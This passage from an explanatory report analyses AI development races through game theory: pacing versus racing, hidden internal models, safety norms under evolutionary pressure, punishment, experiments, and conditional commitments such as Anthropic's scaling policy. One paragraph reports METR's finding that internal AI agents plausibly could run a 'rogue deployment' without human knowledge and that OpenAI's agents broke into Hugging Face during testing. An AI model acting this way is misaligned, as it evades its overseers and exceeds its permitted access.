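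Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *r* − *g*(α − β) is no larger than *r* + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both developers give up by pacing. If the hazard changes with distance above the threshold, λ stands for the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, only the ratios between the rates matter, so they can all be divided by ten and treated as yearly percentages to make the example easier to read. Each developer discounts the future at 30% a year. Its own full-speed progress adds 20% a year to its profit, and its rival's full-speed progress subtracts 10% a year. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard is 9% a year.

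If both developers pace, profits grow by 5% a year and are worth 1/0.25, or 4 years of current profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but are worth only 1/0.29, or about 3.45 years. Pacing is better for both, and this holds whenever the hazard is at least 5% a year.

### When each strategy is an equilibrium

A developer may still race even if both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives two cutoffs for the effective hazard:

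| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, the developers cannot sustain pacing because either one would do better by racing. A developer that starts racing when the two are tied gets at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, and below this cutoff that is more than it would get from pacing.

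The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival will never slow down. If the leader is at the safety threshold and slows to the threshold's speed, there is no danger until the rival catches up. The leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 10% a year in the example. If the hazard is higher than this rate, the leader does better by slowing briefly even though the rival keeps racing, so permanent racing can't be an equilibrium.

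Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other, as in a stag hunt. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and its rival is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.40 years of current profit to the leader if both then race and, by the model's formulas, 3.70 if both then pace. Racing from the start is worth 3.45.

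The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace after catching up. The leader needs far less trust here than in the one-shot stag hunt, because it can resume racing after two years, having lost only its lead.

The follower keeps racing under both strategies. Only the most capable system creates danger in this model, so the follower can raise its profit by catching up without adding to the risk. Slowing down would also give the leader less reason to wait. A leader that has slowed down therefore learns little from watching its rival race, because a rival that plans to pace and one that plans to race forever behave the same way until they catch up.

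Pacing also depends on where the developers start. If the hazard in the example is a constant 9% whenever they are above the threshold, two evenly matched developers will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to race, because they would still face the hazard during the pause and would also lose growth. Developers that wait too long to start pacing may therefore no longer want to.

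### Pausing alone

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on everything the developers have done, such as a grim trigger. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing under the same condition as before, which in the example is a hazard of at least 5% a year.

A developer can also benefit from pausing alone, because its rival fears the disaster too. Suppose two developers reach the threshold together and one pauses. The other now controls the risk by itself, and any disaster it causes would end both developers' profits. If it protects itself by waiting for safety to catch up, it also protects the paused developer. The paused developer loses ground, but it still earns money from its existing models and can start again later.

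A developer can therefore secure a minimum payoff by pausing, even if its rival does not intend to cooperate. Because each developer can count on that minimum later in the race, it can secure more earlier on. Fudenberg and Koh repeat this argument backward through time to find a minimum payoff that holds in every equilibrium. Developers could not earn that much if the risk were too high, so the minimum also limits the probability of disaster by any given date. This limit applies only if safety advances at more than half of full speed and the discount rate is higher than α.

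Cooperation between developers does not always make the world safer. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient developers take turns advancing beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Developers that care only about profit may use their trust in each other to share the gains from taking risks.

### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each developer can see exactly how far its rival has got. In practice, companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, and rivals learn about the model only when the lag ends.

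A developer can use the lag to race in secret. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the cheater is half a year of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can start racing too, but it can't take that lead away. In the yearly example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

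| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

A lag of a few months is a problem here only if the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But if everything happened ten times as fast, as it might in a rapidly growing industry, the permissible lags would be a tenth as long. The six years in the table would become about seven months.

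In the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it to themselves and sell cheaper models trained on its output. Rivals could then learn little about a company's progress from its products.

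Governments often can't see these models either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems but can't demand it without already having oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, either publicly or privately to regulators. Private reports would help regulators, but rivals would learn nothing from them unless regulators shared the information.

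Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did something close to this between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No Chinese developer took part. METR published its findings in May, two months after the study period ended, so even with this unusual openness, rivals got the information late.

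METR's findings also contradict Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a hidden AI model causes no danger until its developer deploys it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during testing. A secret race could therefore end in disaster before any rival could respond. This gives developers more reason to fear cheating, but leaves everyone else less protected if one cheats anyway.

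Seeing more of what rivals do can also make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer can never restart after it stops, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each developer also suspects that the other may never be willing to stop. A shorter delay makes it safer to stop first, since a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow. But it also means that a developer loses less by racing until the other has stopped.

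In one example, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and each developer gives its rival only an 8% chance of being reasonable. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, reasonable developers can still stop at the same time. If the average delay is between about 7 and 28 months, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore do harm where trust is low, at least if stopping is permanent. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, so they are more like the reversible slowdowns in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

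### More than two developers

If there are three developers and one pauses, the other two still race each other, as in the models where developers choose only once. Neither has sole control of the risk, so the paused developer can't rely on their fear of disaster in the same way as it could with a single rival.

Restraint is sometimes possible even with many developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of them. Developers will not go past a certain level of capability if they all see immediately when one of them stops and know that the others are rational. Each one stops because it knows that the rest will see it and follow. But this reasoning fails if even one developer hides its progress or is not trusted to follow.

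### A known hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers know how dangerous racing is. Uncertainty about the danger makes racing more attractive, even if the average estimate stays the same. In the example, suppose both developers think there is a three-in-four chance that racing is harmless and a one-in-four chance that the hazard is 36% a year. The average hazard is still 9% a year, but racing is now worth 4.20 years of current profit, more than the 4 years from pacing. Most of that value comes from the possibility that racing is harmless.

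Experience could strengthen this effect. Each year of racing without a disaster is some evidence that the hazard is low, so developers that have raced and survived may become less willing to slow down. Developers may also disagree about where the safety threshold is. A developer that thinks it is moving at a safe pace could appear to be cheating to a rival that puts the threshold lower, and they would have no published measure to resolve the disagreement.

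### Safety that advances by itself

The safety threshold in the model rises at the same speed whatever the developers do. But real companies do much of the safety research themselves, and they might do more of it during a pause or find that they need stronger AI systems to make progress.

The difference matters because *g* affects both cutoffs. With a constant hazard of 9% in the example, racing is the only equilibrium if safety advances at less than 10% of full speed, and pacing is the only equilibrium if it advances at more than 55%. The example starts at 50%, so a fairly small improvement in safety research would stop permanent racing from being an equilibrium. But both developers benefit from a higher threshold, so each would prefer the other to pay for it.

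Faster safety research would help less if the danger started near zero at the threshold and grew with distance from it. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

### Equal belief in the danger

Pacing is possible only if both developers believe that racing is dangerous enough to avoid. If one of them estimates the hazard at 3% a year, it values racing at 4.35 years of current profit and pacing at 4, so it will race even if it trusts its rival completely. The outcome therefore depends on the less worried developer's estimate.

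AI companies and their staff disagree about the danger. Axios reported in July that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, had compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". A few weeks later, OpenAI paused, but Anthropic carried on because it considered its own safeguards sufficient.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines a similar problem between two countries. Each has its own threshold for how costly it must think a catastrophe would be before it will pause while the other races. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway may pause, while a laggard still thinks it has more to gain by catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard's progress is harmless as long as it stays below the safety threshold. Once the laggard catches up and keeps going, the frontrunner can no longer lower the risk by holding back, because its rival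 now sets the frontier.

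## Can a safety norm survive rivals who pay no penalty for breaking it?

A safety norm is a precaution that developers take because others in their field take it, even though no contract or law requires it. Threats to resume racing can protect a norm among developers that plan far ahead. But companies also copy successful competitors. If developers that skip precautions do better than the rest, a norm can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it.

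*Evolutionary game theory* studies this process by treating behaviors as traits in a population. A trait becomes more common when those who have it earn more than others.

### A race in which developers copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers that race each other in pairs over *W* steps. In each round, a SAFE developer pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an UNSAFE developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps (*s* > 1). The two share a market income, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

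Developers then compare their average earnings per round. Each tends to copy others that earn more, and occasionally one tries something at random.

In a short race, the prize is so large that *b* and *c* hardly matter. If *B*/*W* counts as 1, a developer's earnings per round are roughly these:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Developer unsafe** | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

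The unsafe payoffs include *s* because a faster developer collects the prize in fewer rounds. If *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 60%, an unsafe developer gets 0.6 against a safe rival and 0.3 against an unsafe one. Two safe developers get 0.5 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behavior needs a higher risk than that to spread. In a large population, the strategy more likely to displace the other is the one that does better against an even mix of the two. Safe behavior passes this test when 1/2 + 0 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, there are three ranges:

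| Probability of a setback | Developers earn most if all are | Behavior that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

In the middle range, developers would benefit from a safety norm but don't get one. When the risk exceeds 67%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival does best by being safe too. Unsafe behavior still displaces safe behavior more easily than the reverse until the risk reaches 78%.

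Retaliation does not help in a short race. Han and colleagues include a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and then only matches the rival's speed, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize. The threshold therefore stays at 78%.

More competitors make it harder for safe behavior to spread. With *N* developers in each race, it spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(*N*·*H*·*s*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. The threshold is 88% for three developers, 92% for four and 94% for five, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, and one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the rest. However many developers there are, they would all prefer to be safe when the risk is above 33%.

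### Long races and lost customers

If the prize is a long way off, developers depend on their market income, and copying a rival's last move becomes effective. Han and colleagues use an example in which *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. By their formulas, developers that are safe only if their rival is safe can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, compared with 64% for developers that are always safe.

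Developers earn more from all-round safety only above 50%, so between 25% and 50% a safety norm can spread even though it costs developers money. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range.

Customers can also enforce a norm in a long race. Suppose that in each round they have an even chance of discovering an unsafe developer's conduct and refusing its product for that round. With the same numbers, unconditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones at any level of risk. But in a short race, the thresholds don't change even if customers stay away for many rounds, because the lost sales are tiny compared with the prize. Reputation is therefore weak protection against a company that expects to gain a decisive lead soon.

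### When the damage falls on others

Han and colleagues also model a case where a setback destroys part or all of a safe rival's earnings. This does not strengthen the norm. In a short race it changes nothing, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to destroy.

In a long race, shared damage favors unsafe behavior. If a setback ruins both developers instead of only the unsafe one, the threshold for conditional safety rises from 25% to 50%, and the threshold for unconditional safety rises from 64% to 74%. The unsafe developer loses no more than before, but its safe rival now loses too, so safe behavior looks less worth copying.

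Counting damage to the public lowers the risk at which society prefers safety. Han and colleagues leave this damage out because they define "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. Suppose each setback costs outsiders *L* times what it costs the unsafe developer. In a short race, society as a whole then prefers safety when *p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *L*). If outsiders lose as much as the developer, the threshold falls from 33% to 17%, and if they lose nine times as much, it falls to about 3%.

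Developers don't bear those losses, so safe behavior still spreads only above 78%. The advice to leave fast development alone when the risk is low therefore holds only if the people taking the risk also bear nearly all the damage.

### Who pays for punishment?

Developers could enforce a norm by punishing violators, but punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off too. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish anyway. They put 240 students in groups of four and gave each 20 units of money per round. Every unit contributed to a group project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units. If one kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student ended up with 44 and the others with 24.

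The students played six rounds in which they could punish another group member by paying 1 unit to take 3 from them, and six rounds in which they could not. Groups changed every round, so nobody could benefit later from punishing someone. Contributions declined when students could not punish and rose when they could. About 84% of the students punished someone at least once. Fehr and Gächter had found the same pattern in an experiment published in 2000. Cooperation in that experiment was strongest in groups that stayed together, as a group of competing companies does.

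Punishment costs little in this game. A free rider gains 12 units by not contributing, and the other three players can cancel that gain by buying five deductions between them, for less than 2 units each.

In a race, the cost of punishing may be lost speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe developers slow down a rival after it has been unsafe. They might report it to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. The punisher slows down as well. If both lose the same amount of speed, the formulas give these thresholds for a short race of 100 steps with *s* at 1.5:

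| Speed that each loses | Risk above which punishers displace unsafe developers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

Mild punishment achieves little, because the punisher slows itself down and still loses. At a severity of 1.5, neither developer can finish, so an unsafe developer gains nothing from racing a punisher. Severe enough punishment can therefore work in this race even when it slows the punisher as much as the target.

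Punishment can suppress useful development when it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from its rival, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishers then spread even when the risk is low and developers would earn more if all went fast. A company in this position would also have a reason to accuse a rival that had done nothing dangerous.

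A safe developer that never punishes others benefits from the norm without helping to enforce it. Once unsafe developers have disappeared, punishers earn no more than these developers, so the number of punishers can fall by chance. Unsafe developers can then return. In the model by Han and colleagues, the population can go through this cycle repeatedly.

Rewards have a similar weakness. A safe developer can give up some of its own speed to help another safe developer, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If it gives up 1.5 and the other gains 3, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. The threshold falls only if the other gains more than the helper gives up. Developers that accept help without giving any always do better than the helpers, so helpers remain rare. Helpers still make it easier for safe behavior to return after it has died out.

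Rewards do not hold back fast development when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can promise each other to be safe before they race. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that breaks its promise faces punishment from its partner or an outside institution, but one that openly refuses to promise can be unsafe without penalty.

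At low risk, developers that openly refuse to promise safety become the most common type, so fast development continues. In the lower part of the risk range where safety needs support, the most successful developers promise to be safe, keep their word if the rival also promises, and punish a rival that cheats, but they are unsafe if the rival refuses to promise. At higher risks, developers are safe without a promise.

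A safety norm can survive rivals that face no penalty if developers act safely only when their rivals promise to do the same. A rival that refuses to promise gains nothing, because these developers won't act safely when racing against it. Rivals that promise and then cheat are a bigger problem, and some persist if punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheater.

Whenever a promise-keeper races a refuser, both are unsafe. With two developers, the refuser makes only that race unsafe. But if five companies all compete with each other and one is unsafe, the other four have to decide whether to stay safe.

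### One permanent violator

Suppose each of five developers can take a precaution that costs it 20 a round and reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 8 to each of the five. One developer never takes the precaution. The other four are *conditional cooperators*, which take it as long as enough others do.

| Number of safe developers | Each safe developer gets | Each unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|
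| 5 | 40 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 52 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

In the version of Han and colleagues' 2019 model with more than two developers, a conditional cooperator becomes unsafe as soon as any other developer has been unsafe. With one permanent violator, the four conditional cooperators are all safe in the first round and all unsafe in the second, and their payoffs drop from 32 to 20.

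The norm can also break down gradually. Suppose one of five developers violates it in the first round, leaving each of the other four with three safe rivals. To keep complying, A needs four safe rivals, B needs three, C two and D one. A therefore stops complying in the second round, which leaves B with only two safe rivals. B stops in the third round, C in the fourth and D in the fifth. Only A stopped because of the first violation alone, but its departure led the others to stop in turn.

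A small change in tolerance can preserve the norm. If B needed only two safe rivals, B, C and D would stay safe after A left and get 24 each, more than the 20 they would get if everyone were unsafe. If A needed only three, all four would stay safe and get 32 each. Two safe developers would get only 16 each, so in this example a safe subgroup needs at least three members to be worthwhile.

Too much tolerance is also dangerous. If three members would keep complying whatever the fourth did, the fourth could leave and get 44 instead of 32. The subgroup therefore has to tolerate the permanent violator but react when one of its own members leaves.

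If the others used a grim trigger, abandoning safety for good once a member left, that member would get 44 once and 20 in every later round, so it would stay only if its discount factor were at least 0.5. The minimum would be 0.375 with all five developers safe and 0.75 for a subgroup of three, so each permanent violator makes the norm harder for the rest to sustain.

The threat to stop is also hard to believe, since the three remaining developers would get 24 by carrying on and only 20 by stopping. They could more credibly threaten to fine the member that left if fining cost them as little as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Five deductions would then take 15 from that member, more than the 12 it gained, and cost the other three less than 2 each.

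None of this helps if the violator's speed wins it the whole prize. In the short race that Han and colleagues describe, four safe developers lose the prize to one unsafe developer no matter how tolerant they are of each other. If the unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), a safe developer would have to start more than a third of the race ahead to win. A subgroup of safe developers can keep its norm if the violator starts that far behind, or if the subgroup's members can earn enough without the prize.

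### What people do in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this race online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed.

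The winner received a prize worth £2 but, unlike the losers, could lose all its earnings from the race. The probability of that loss was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Participants made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to Domingos and Han's prediction, participants were no safer at 90% than at 60%. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict how they played.

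People were much less sensitive to risk than the evolutionary theory suggests. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that when players strongly tend to copy successful strategies, Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts 99% unsafe choices at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Domingos and Han could bring their model close to the data only by assuming that players had a weak tendency to copy success and often changed strategy at random.

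The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a participant would do. In one of Domingos and Han's main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. This fits the five-developer example, where one violation tends to provoke another among conditional cooperators. But participants couldn't punish or talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether doing so could have stopped unsafe choices from spreading.

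The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each additional step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Domingos and Han excluded participants' first choices. After a player had chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimated relationship was reversed, with a bigger lead associated with more unsafe choices. Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that neither establishes cause and effect.

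### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the race with seven AI language models and compared the first five rounds with the human data. The rate of unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was 54%, close to the human rate of 56%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

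Similar averages could hide different behavior. Pham and colleagues found that the opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor of unsafe choices for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The evolutionary model predicts that safety gets harder to sustain as competitors are added, but these figures show no steady trend in that direction. However, the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

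When Pham and colleagues' prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested how well another, smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, since rewording the prompt could make a careful player reckless.

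### From a hundred developers to a handful

Only a few companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, so the thresholds from a population of 100 are not forecasts. One company's decision can change the whole field, and executives can think ahead and negotiate as well as copy their rivals.

A few well-connected developers might help a safety norm survive in a larger industry. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated developers that race only against those they are connected to. When all had the same number of connections, the results barely differed from those in a population where everyone races everyone. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe behavior became much less common. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could shift a whole population by influencing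 a well-connected minority. But the leading AI companies all compete directly with each other, which is much closer to the case where networks made little difference.

The winner-takes-all prize may be the least realistic assumption. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and points to arrangements that favor cooperation, such as shared safety tests and joint searches for weaknesses in AI models. In the short race with two developers, a safe developer gets no prize even if its unsafe rival suffers a setback. If it won the prize in that case, the threshold for safe behavior to spread would fall from 78% to about 54%. A safety norm therefore has a better chance where customers can turn to a slower company after a faster one fails.

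Companies also have far more at stake than people playing for £2, and the experiment left out the harm their mistakes can do to outsiders. The finding that people respond to what a rival has just done is the most likely to carry over, since earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas found the same.

But the players in all of these games agree on which moves are safe, while AI companies do not, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in August 2026. Under a strict rule like the one Han and colleagues use, a single disputed judgment would be enough to end the norm.

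## Which promises give rivals a reason to hold back?

Developers that only watch each other can misread a rival's move and start a race that none of them wanted. A developer can reduce that risk by announcing what it will do and on what terms. Some promises made by AI companies apply whatever rivals do. Others are *conditional commitments*, promises to hold back that apply only if stated facts about rivals are true.

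### How a promise becomes believable

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can influence others through commitment, by giving up some of their own freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

Promises are harder to make believable than threats. A person whose threat works never has to carry it out, but a person whose promise persuades the other side to do its part still has to keep it, even if they would gain more by breaking it. Schelling described several ways to deal with this. People can sign a contract that a court will enforce, stake their reputation, or hand the decision to someone who has no wish to change it. They can also divide a large promise into small ones. Two developers that want a six-month delay could agree on it one month at a time, so that neither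 risks much more than a month's lead. These methods work only if the other side can see whether the person who made the promise has kept it.

### Unconditional promises and matching promises

An unconditional promise to be careful can persuade a rival to hold back in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where a rival does better by racing even if it believes the promise. To make such a promise credible, the developer has to do something it can't quickly reverse, such as giving up computing power it would need to race.

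A promise to match the rival can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rival chooses first, and the developer sees the choice and copies it. The rival then gets 3 by being careful and 1 by being careless, so it will be careful.

The threat to race a careless rival is credible, because a developer facing one gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. The promise to be careful is weaker, because once the rival has held back, the developer can get 5 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it. The promise is therefore credible only if breaking it would reduce the developer's payoff by more than 2, for example through damages, lost staff or lost trust.

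The rival doesn't have to be certain that the developer will keep its word. If it thinks the probability is *k*, it gains 3*k* on average by being careful and 1 by being careless, so it will be careful if *k* is at least 1/3.

### When both developers promise to match

If two developers each promise to hold back as long as the other does, they keep their promises if both hold back, but also if neither does, because then neither promise takes effect. The promises make joint restraint possible, but one developer still has to hold back first.

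They also depend on *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Suppose both developers really are ready to hold back, but each recognizes this in the other with a probability of only 0.7, independently of what the other sees. The possible results are:

| | B recognizes A's compliance | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A recognizes B's compliance** | Both promises take effect: 49% | Only A holds back: 21% |
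| **A does not** | Only B holds back: 21% | Neither holds back: 9% |

Both promises take effect only 49% of the time, even though both developers are sincere. The other 51% of cases all tend to end in a race, because a developer that holds back alone will soon notice that the other is racing and stop holding back too. With three developers, each has to recognize that the other two are complying. That takes six correct judgments, which all happen only about 12% of the time. For even odds of joint restraint, each judgment would have to succeed about 89% of the time.

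A shared inspector would make it more likely that both developers hold back, even if it were no more accurate than separate inspectors. If it has a 70% chance of recognizing that both are complying, and both accept its verdict, they hold back together 70% of the time and neither ever holds back alone.

What the developers do by default matters even more. Each developer in the table races until it sees proof that the other is holding back. If each instead held back until it saw proof that the other was racing, two sincere developers would both hold back every time, even if compliance was hard to prove. But under this rule, a cheater may go unnoticed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gets 5 if its rival doesn't notice and 1 if the rival notices and responds at once. Cheating gains nothing on average as long as the rival would notice at least half of the time.

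### Promises that depend on who is ahead

A developer can also promise to hold back only while it is in the lead. If it is six months ahead and wants to keep a two-month lead, it can delay for up to four months while its rival carries on at full speed. The developer gives up fairly little by doing this, so the promise is easier to believe. But the rival gets no reward for slowing down, and if the rival speeds up, the leader's delay only ends sooner.

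The rival does learn that the leader will not use its advantage to get further ahead. That may calm a rival that is racing mainly because it fears the leader will gain a decisive lead. But the leader usually judges for itself whether it is still ahead, so it can end its obligation by deciding that it isn't.

In its Charter (2018), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

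In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, a believable promise of this kind could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of one fully hostile rival can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without being overtaken, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster. If the rival promised not to overtake, the leader could choose complete safety and the risk would fall to zero. But if a third, equally hostile developer were level with that rival and had promised nothing, the risk would return to 90%.

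The Charter's promise is hard for a leading developer to rely on, because OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. If the leader slowed down in the hope of OpenAI's help, OpenAI could decide that it didn't qualify and overtake it.

### Promises that wait for enough signatures

In an *assurance contract*, nobody owes anything until a set number of parties have joined. Similarly, Demis Hassabis supports a pause if every competitor joins.

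Suppose the five developers from the previous section, which each get 40 a round if all take a precaution and 20 if none does, are offered a contract that binds them to take the precaution only if all five sign. A developer that refuses is left with 20, while one that signs gets 40 if the others sign too and loses nothing if they don't. All five therefore have a reason to sign, and none of them has to go first.

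A single refusal would block this contract. If one developer will never sign, the other four do better with a contract that needs only four signatures, which gives each of them 32. But if all five were willing, one of them would be tempted to stay out of the four-signature contract and collect 52 while the other four took the precaution. The best number of signatures to require is therefore the number of willing developers, each of which has a reason to hide its willingness.

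An assurance contract solves the problem of who goes first, but once it takes effect it still needs enforcement, as other agreements do. With four or five members, any one member gains 12 a round by secretly dropping the precaution. A deposit that a cheater would lose could remove the temptation, if it were worth more than that gain and inspectors could detect the cheating.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

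Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how one company's promise changed under competition. The first version, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. In the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and says the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

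Anthropic's policy did allow exceptions, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act.

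The promise was more prominent than the exception, which was in a footnote. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

The policy gave rivals little reason to pause. If Anthropic had stopped, they would have gained time and customers, and the policy offered them nothing for stopping too. Anthropic mainly hoped for other effects. When it announced the policy, it said the prospect of a pause would push it to solve safety problems so that it could continue scaling. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and other companies did adopt similar frameworks.

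### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

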